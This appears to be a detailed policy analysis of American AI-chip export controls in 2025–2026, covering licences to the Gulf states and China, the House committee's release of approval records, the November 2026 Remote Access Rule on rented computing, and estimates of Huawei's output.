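Chip sales under the agreements still needed export licenses, which took months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

The table compares these amounts with the Diffusion Rule's three-year country quota of 790 million TPP. It counts each GB300 as one B300, with a TPP of 54,000, and assumes the chips in the Reuters report are the same kind.

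| Amount | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the three-year quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first phase | 18,000 | 0.97 billion | 1.2 |
| November 2025 license, each company | 35,000 | 1.89 billion | 2.4 |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 5.4 billion | 6.8 |
| Reported total for the Emirates, per year | 500,000 | 27 billion | 34 |

A company as large as G42 would probably have applied to become a national validated end user, so the ceiling for those companies is a better comparison than the quota. The Diffusion Rule set that ceiling at 1.58 billion TPP for the end of 2025 and 1.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The November license was therefore about as large as the rule would have allowed an approved company a few weeks later.

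The reported plan departed much further from the rule. One year of G42's share would have exceeded the cumulative ceiling for 2027. The American companies' 400,000 chips a year would have been equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. The rule limited any one country outside Tier 1 to 7 percent of a company's worldwide total, so these companies would have needed the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s worldwide to place that many in the Emirates.

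The licenses set maximum quantities, so they don't show how many chips arrived. Microsoft gave one of the clearer accounts of deliveries. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (the generation before the H100) in the Emirates under Biden administration licenses, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. If Microsoft converts chips by TPP, the two amounts total about half of one country quota.

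BIS eased the license rules for the Emirates in July 2026, and in November Commerce made a similar agreement with Qatar.

### Pax Silica

The State Department started Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership among countries that supply or use the materials, factories and data centers behind AI. The Emirates and Qatar joined the next month. Joining may improve a country's standing in Washington, but BIS still decides on chip licenses.

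In August 2026 the State Department added a trade program, the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department sought to commit up to $50 million for a "credentialing and provenance platform". The platform would record where chips, minerals and related goods come from so that they can move faster between member countries. The department planned to test it with Panama's ports and customs agencies.

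This might shorten the time a licensed shipment to a buyer in Abu Dhabi spends in ports. A reliable record of each shipment could also make it harder to relabel chips on the way, but it would be less useful against a buyer who resells them after delivery.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within the October 2023 export limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15 percent of an H100's, but it has more and faster memory. That memory makes it good at running trained models, an advantage TPP doesn't measure. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and applied the same requirement to other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, including AMD's MI308.

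AMD expected the requirement to cost it about $800 million. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* put Nvidia's write-off at $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's first estimate. Nvidia eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion.

Three months later the administration reversed its position. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it they would approve H20 licenses, and AMD received the same assurance for the MI308. The administration had insisted throughout its trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). The United States wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for many high-tech products.

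Bessent's admission leaves the purpose of the April restriction unclear. Officials may have imposed it for security reasons and later decided it was worth trading, or they may have intended to trade it from the start. Either way, Beijing learned that it could bargain over American chip controls.

In August the administration also asked for a share of the revenue from AI chip sales in China. Huang agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and AMD accepted the same terms. The arrangement raised legal questions because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing it.

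In the end there was little revenue to share. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both have a TPP of about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's. In April, the administration had considered even the H20 sensitive enough to need a license.

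BIS made the change official on January 15, 2026, by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have drawn the line just above the chips it wanted to allow. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

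- The sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Chinese buyers needed export compliance procedures, including screening of their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
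- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

The last two conditions work together. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide, explains that chips made abroad must enter the United States, and the duty on them must be paid, before a seller can export them under a license. A chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai must therefore pass through the United States. The government collects its 25 percent on the import, which avoids the ban on taxing exports.

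ArentFox Schiff adds that the presumption of denial remained for sales to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. This must refer to companies taking delivery outside China, since otherwise the new policy would cover hardly anyone. Tencent could hope to get H200s in Shenzhen but could expect a refusal for its own data center in Malaysia. If BIS worried mainly about the chips reaching the Chinese military, it would make more sense to be stricter about deliveries inside China than outside it.

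Commerce also consulted Nvidia about the license conditions, and Nvidia consulted its Chinese customers. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, Alibaba and ByteDance proposed edits, and Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views to the American agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department answered that licensing agencies have long discussed conditions directly with applicants. That is a fair defense of consulting Nvidia, but it doesn't explain why the buyers the conditions were meant to restrain got to comment on a draft.

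### Where the figure of 879,868 chips comes from

The best evidence on licenses comes from BIS records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19, 2026. The committee's accompanying press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reported requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for "more than 879,000". Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact number approved as 879,868, which covers December 2025 to May 2026 and includes both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

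| Buyer | Approved chips |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD |
| ByteDance | About 150,000, half from each |
| Didi | 99,780, of which 75,000 from AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000, all from Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | About 358,000 |

Even if all these chips were H200s, they would total 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule gave India. On paper, BIS had approved far more computing power for an embargoed country in six months than the rule's quota would have allowed most friendly countries.

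BIS still approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. The committee did not say in its press release how many of the other 2.5 million chips BIS had refused and how many were still under review. The administration turned down a request from Nvidia to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

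The number 75,000 appears so often in the approvals that it was probably a limit on what one supplier could sell to one customer. By the estimates implied in BIS's January 2025 ceilings, a Chinese company with 75,000 H200s would have had the computing power that a leading American developer had some time in 2024. If it also received 75,000 AMD chips, it would have reached the level of early 2025, though it would have had trouble using both kinds in a single cluster.

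The committee criticized BIS for approving sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who found it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips went to such companies. His percentage is right for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together, but the Pentagon listed the last three only in June 2026, after the approvals, as RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out. Tencent, whose share was 17 percent, had been on the list since January 2025. BIS therefore knowingly approved 150,000 chips for a listed company, which supports McGuire's criticism even without the other three.

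### Shipments of the H200

Very few chips had shipped when BIS granted these approvals. By May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any chips. The records Mast published list the orders as "not shipped".

On July 14 Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported negligible deliveries, though the number of licensed buyers was growing.

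Shipments then increased. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s.

Many more chips may have reached Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. One person said several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months.

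The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or many arrived after October 25. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May, but at least 225,000 of those were AMD's, so 600,000 would also be over 90 percent of the Nvidia chips approved. BIS may have approved more later, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

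On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and expected no such sales in the next quarter. Huang had resigned five days earlier during a board investigation of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Public attention to Nvidia's Chinese business probably contributed to the decision, though Beijing's import limits had already made that business unreliable.

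Government policy stayed the same. On November 20, Bessent said he "wouldn't anticipate any change", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that by November 24 Huang was returning as chief executive after President Trump lobbied for him.

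### The argument for selling to China

Huang is the best-known advocate of selling to China. Hawkins reported that Huang has called the chip controls a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. He wants American technology to be a global standard, like the dollar. The argument is that Chinese programmers who can't get Nvidia's chips will leave CUDA and write for Huawei's chips instead, giving Huawei the revenue and better software it needs to compete elsewhere.

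Officials adopted much of this argument. Kessler said in January 2026 that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick, Sacks and Krishnan had made similar arguments in 2025. Sacks opposed the AI Overwatch Act, a bill sponsored by Mast that would let Congress block chip sales to adversaries. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the country against China.

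These sales have so far made up 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, too little to determine what it can spend on research. Full access would matter more, because the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would be worth about $100 billion at $30,000 each.

### The argument against selling to China

Mast thinks chips are what Chinese laboratories lack. At a hearing in January 2026 he said that if Nvidia could sell its chips to China freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The expert witnesses did not believe China would soon take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programs. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had raised much the same objection to Krishnan's market-share argument.

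Mast also thinks that even a temporary advantage matters, because AI helps to improve other AI. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he argued that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If he is right, a year of extra chips for Chinese laboratories could have lasting effects, but the same chips would do less harm if progress is steadier, as Sacks believed in 2025.

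A week after the hearing, the committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). By then the bill included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. In April, after a classified briefing from four agencies, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, declared that export controls had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

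The shortage itself is easier to see from prices. CNA reports that at the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that much if domestic chips could do the same work. Chinese chips have also yet to match some of the H200's abilities, especially for training models with Nvidia's software.

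The conditions on sales are a weaker safeguard than Commerce suggests. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. The report does not establish that the chips were licensed, and the university may have bought them on the unofficial market. But having more H200s in China gives such buyers more possible sources.

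### Beijing's limits on imports

Beijing has tried to benefit from Nvidia's chips without depending on them, although both advocates and opponents of selling tend to assume that China will buy whatever America sells. CNA cites a report that Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models.

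This division of the market is unattractive for the United States. Chinese laboratories would get American chips for the work that domestic chips do worst, while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would keep the larger and faster-growing business of serving users. Beijing's rationing weakens Huang's argument in particular, because a government that limits American chips to avoid dependence won't become dependent just because Washington offers more. The harm Mast fears would also be smaller, as long as Beijing keeps the number of American chips low.

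Nvidia may be able to keep its Chinese customers without selling them the H200. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. Nvidia has not yet delivered them, and Beijing could block them too. If the cards arrive, Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, and Chinese laboratories will still be short of the best chips for training.

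## The November 2026 rule: formal repeal and new controls on remote access

A Chinese company that could not get H200s at home could still rent them in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule, restricts such rentals. It took effect on November 19, 2026. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

The new restrictions concern "covered companies", meaning customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because of a recent executive order, but the new name did not change which chips the rules cover.

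BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What BIS removed and what it kept

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS removed:

- the worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, and with it the country tiers and quotas;
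- the control on model weights (4E091) and the matching foreign direct product rule for weights produced abroad;
- the license exceptions for allied buyers (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) and small orders (Low Processing Performance);
- the validated end user program for data centers.

BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception for factories and warehouses. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). That scope, which comes from the replaced rule, matters more because the new control depends on it. BIS now wants to control chips going to data centers in Germany or Japan if Chinese customers will use them, so it needs jurisdiction over chips going anywhere.

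The repeal changed little for most sellers, who had ignored the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, but it did end some confusion. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had to remind exporters in May 2026 that the older license requirements still applied. The repeal also means that a Saudi university can no longer argue that the exception for small orders, which had remained in the regulations, lets it buy chips without a license.

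Ending the weights control had no immediate effect either, because BIS had never enforced it. Without it, an American developer can apparently sell a copy of its best closed model to an ordinary Chinese company without a license, as long as no other restriction applies, such as those on military uses. Oddly, a cloud provider in Singapore needs a license to rent the same company a few hundred advanced chips.

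### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the seller knows that the data center gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same requirement applies to servers containing the chips and to related software and technology. No license exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

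An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

This is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, by the National Law Review's count. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. It takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 of its B300s, or four of its 72-chip B300 racks.

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips, but the threshold is far too low to be explained by frontier training alone. At a third of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS also mentions running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve many users. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large amount of computing power from many small contracts. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Those chips would work quite well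 for a chatbot but badly for training one large model, because they would lack fast links between sites.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a license. But the Diffusion Rule's limit counted all the chips a buyer received in a year, whoever used them, while the new one counts only the computing power available to covered companies. A data center with 50,000 H100s and no such customers is therefore unaffected.

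BIS appears to count the combined access of all covered companies at a site. Three Chinese customers renting 300 H100s each would then put a data center over the threshold, although none would exceed it alone.

The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centers, meaning separate sites that share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole", even if the only link is digital. For example, if a provider rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Jakarta and another 400 in Bangkok, each site has 6.3 million TPP. If the provider runs them as a single pool, the total is 12.7 million and it needs a license. Large cloud companies usually pool their sites because much of a cloud service's efficiency comes from pooling. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies from the rest.

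The control does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The National Law Review interprets the rule as still allowing a Chinese company to rent any number of H100s in Virginia. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt.

### What a seller has to find out

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a German data center operator. Germany is not one of the countries where every sale needs a license, but the seller still has to go through these steps:

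1. It asks the operator for the results of its checks on customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. If the operator refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the problem before it ships.
3. If the answers show that covered companies will have access to more than 12 million TPP, the seller applies for a license.
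4. If they don't, the seller can ship without one. It must tell the operator that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's permission.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as elsewhere in export law. BIS can also settle any doubt by telling a company that a particular sale needs a license.

The checks are hardest in borderline cases. The license requirement depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but BIS's note on the checks covers any ownership or control, direct or indirect. Holland & Knight thinks BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly to include control as well as ownership. According to the National Law Review, BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". That aim is sensible, but the rule leaves cloud providers unsure how to treat, for example, a Singapore start-up whose Chinese founder moved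 there two years ago and whose largest investor is in Shanghai.

The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner. If a provider rents chips to a Singaporean laboratory that trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, the computing power counts as provided "for" the Chinese company. Read literally, this could cover a French developer that rents chips in France and has a Chinese bank as a customer. BIS probably meant to target middlemen, and it could say so in a final rule. As written, the provision is the closest remaining equivalent to the old control on model weights, though it restricts the chips used to make a model rather than the model itself.

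### Changes of use, exemptions and the 90-day deadline

The license requirement still applies after a chip is delivered. For example, a Thai operator might buy H100s for local banks and a year later decide to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts normally fall outside the EAR, but BIS does not allow that exclusion here.

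BIS made one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese online retailer can rent as many chips as it likes to recommend products to its customers, provided that the chips are used for nothing else and their supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. BIS's reason is that recommender systems don't pose the same security threat, which seems right, but the same H100 can run either a recommender system or a chatbot. A provider often can't see which one a customer is running, and the supplier that must report the arrangement is further removed from the customer.

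Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Otherwise they must stop serving these companies or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends heavily on how quickly BIS processes applications. Legal 500 lists the status of a provider still waiting on day 91 as an open question.

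WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. If a data center received its chips lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is exporting anything and the use has not changed. BIS can put pressure on such a provider mainly by blocking its next chip order, because a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind.

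### Five more countries, and the Emirates

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips need a license regardless of the customer. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter license requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

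The license requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For exports to these companies, the exporter only has to file monthly reports with BIS. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for its first server. BIS presumably trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily. But the exclusion also gives them a considerable advantage in five growing markets. Foreign governments had complained that the Diffusion Rule favored American cloud companies, and the governments of these five markets have good reason to make the same complaint about the new rule.

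Holland & Knight counts the United Arab Emirates among the countries with a new license requirement, whereas Legal 500 says BIS preserved the favorable treatment it gave the Emirates in July 2026. Both say that most sales need a license, but that a seller needs none if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of companies that BIS has approved. Legal 500 adds that BIS reviews license applications under a presumption of approval.

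The disagreement is probably about wording. AI chip exports to the Emirates had required licenses since 2023 because the country was in group D:4, and in July BIS changed its country groups. If that change removed the Emirates from D:4, BIS had to name the country to keep the requirement, which would make an existing rule look new in a comparison of the two texts. A&O Shearman's summary fits this explanation, since it links the Emirati requirement to the July rule. Approved Emirati companies must still comply with the data-center control, so G42 cannot rent thousands of H100s to a Chinese company without a license.

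### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company can also try to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs licenses for AI chips, including the five new ones.

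A factory also needs a license to transfer a chip in part a of 3A090 to any country if BIS has neither "approved" nor "authorized" the chip's designer. Only designers from a group of friendly countries and Taiwan can be authorized. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israeli designers from authorization, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Comparison with the Diffusion Rule

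| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote Access Rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | All, with exceptions for allied buyers, small orders, factories and approved data centers | About 45 for every sale; all foreign countries for data centers serving covered companies above the threshold |
| Quantity limits | 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country for 2025–2027; separate limits for approved companies | No limit on a country's or company's purchases; license needed above 12 million TPP of access for covered companies |
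| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | No control |
| Rented computing | Limits on renting chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models | License above the threshold for training or running models, except recommender systems |
| American companies abroad | At least half of computing power at home and no more than 7 percent in any Tier 2 country, for universal status | No limits on location; excluded from the license requirement in the five new countries |

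In 2025 BIS was mainly concerned with where companies put large clusters, and it is now mainly concerned with who uses the chips.

Under the Diffusion Rule, an Indian company that wanted 100,000 H100s, twice India's quota, would have needed to become a national validated end user, with guards, audits and an agreement between the Indian and US governments. Now it needs no license and only has to tell its supplier about its customers. A Malaysian company that wants 1,500 H100s for Malaysian hospitals is worse off. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have covered it, but now it has to apply for a license.

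The new approach is better targeted if the danger comes from China, because the Indian company's cluster helps a Chinese laboratory only if the laboratory can use it. But the Remote Access Rule doesn't address the other worry behind the Diffusion Rule, that a company in a friendly country might train a dangerous model or let someone steal its weights.

### BIS's authority over rented computing

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip over a network receives none of these, only the results of the chip's calculations. According to the law firm WilmerHale, BIS's guidance for years was that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". The firm thinks BIS now appears to be claiming authority to regulate a service, and that it is unclear whether the law fully allows this.

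On paper, the new control regulates the export of chips for a certain use rather than the remote access service itself. BIS has long controlled goods for missile or chemical weapons programs in this way, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This reasoning works well for new sales. If BIS can forbid a seller to ship chips to a Chinese company, it can probably also forbid shipping them to a data center that a Chinese company will use. The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed, where only the customer changes. Under the EAR, however, a change in an item's end use within a foreign country counts as a transfer.

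BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act weakens its case. The bill would explicitly empower the agency to restrict access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it claimed to have already. BIS's support is not conclusive, however, since agencies often support bills that would settle a doubt in their favor.

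A court may never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most ordinary judicial review, and few companies that depend on Nvidia chips will want to sue the agency that licenses those chips. Companies are more likely to raise the issue in their comments, or if BIS tries to fine someone.

### The claim that rentals were already illegal

BIS went further in its introduction to the rule, claiming that some rentals had needed a license since 2023. The control it issued that year covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says that this "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such a company. In its view, the phrase also covers chips the company bought through somebody else, and chips in a data center where it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than half the computing power. BIS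 advises anyone who has broken this requirement to report themselves.

The older control has no minimum size, so it covers different companies from the new one. A provider that bought 300 H100s to rent 200 of them to a Chinese company is well below the new control's 12 million TPP minimum, but its customer uses two thirds of the site. On BIS's reading, it already needed a license under the older control. A provider with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to the same customer is renting out less than half, so its past business was legal, but it needs a license from now on.

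The text gives BIS some support, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". When a provider buys chips on the instructions of a single Chinese client and gives that client the whole data center, it is hard to say that the chips were for anyone else.

BIS's actions in the meantime point the other way. In the 2023 rule, BIS asked cloud companies for advice on how to deal with customers who rent chips. Its May 2025 warning about training Chinese models covered only certain military uses, which implied that other training was allowed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable", and the National Law Review mocked them at length. The 50 percent test is the weakest part, since providers seem to have had no way of knowing about it before November 2026.

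To keep an existing Chinese customer, a provider must apply for a license by February and disclose its past business with that customer to BIS. If the customer used more than half the site, the disclosure may reveal a violation. The provider could instead drop the customer quietly and hope that BIS does not investigate the earlier business.

### The Megaspeed affair and the timing of the rule

BIS released the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a coincidence that most coverage noted. Huang left after reports of an affair with a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence (Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026)).

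Megaspeed is an official Nvidia partner. In three years it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's largest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, which relays a CNN report. It installed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centers across Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean officials have investigated whether it illegally passed some of them to Chinese buyers.

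None of the serious allegations is proven. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the executive left in August 2025. Beijing called the spying claim groundless, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* summarizes the most detailed official account, from Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry. The ministry had been investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases, not espionage, since February 2025. A year later the police found insufficient evidence that the executive had committed those offenses, but gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six others remains open.

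Megaspeed's business shows the gap that the rule addresses, even if the company smuggled nothing. It could buy chips for Southeast Asia without a license and rent them to Chinese customers. Before November, most lawyers read the regulations as allowing this. If Megaspeed did smuggle chips, the rental control would not have stopped it, but the license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbors might have, because BIS would have seen the orders first.

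The scandal probably determined when the rule came out and which side of the administration won, but it can't explain the rule's content. The rule runs to 132 pages and must have taken months to write. Officials had discussed restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand in 2025, and the House had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier. By the time the rule came out, Congress had called Huang to testify, and Morrison Foerster describes predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of chip exports. Governments in the region were also reacting. Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

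There is good evidence that the administration was split over the rule. BIS's press release (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally announce that others wrote their regulations, and the Treasury does not usually write export controls. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

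Treasury Secretary Bessent had also accused the Commerce Department of obstructing efforts to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. He said the Treasury, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months. The New York Times reported that a Commerce inquiry into the company stalled after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted an official, an account the department has not publicly accepted. Bessent is a party to the dispute, and Commerce may have had undisclosed reasons for waiting.

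BIS has to administer the rule, whoever wrote it. Its licensing officers must decide case by case whether a provider in Johor or Jakarta may keep its Chinese customers, but by late November BIS had not explained what factors they would consider.

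## What the evidence says about substitution, dependence and diversion

Officials have defended their chip policies with claims about what happens to chips abroad. Supporters of exports say that buyers who can't get American chips will turn to Huawei, and that buyers who do get them will stay with American technology. Supporters of controls say that chips sold to third countries often end up serving Chinese companies. Researchers can only partly check these claims, because nobody has a complete count of the chips in any country, and several of the best estimates draw on the same press reports and on one another.

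### Huawei's production

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against complacency because China was investing heavily in production.

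Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum. Kessler was talking about production capacity, while many of the chips Huawei finished in 2025 contained foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. A teardown of its leading chip, the 910C, found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Both figures could be right if Kessler meant only what Chinese factories could make by themselves, but he may also have underestimated Huawei.

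For 2026 Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips. It got there by adding up Huawei's sources of memory, which it considers the bottleneck:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
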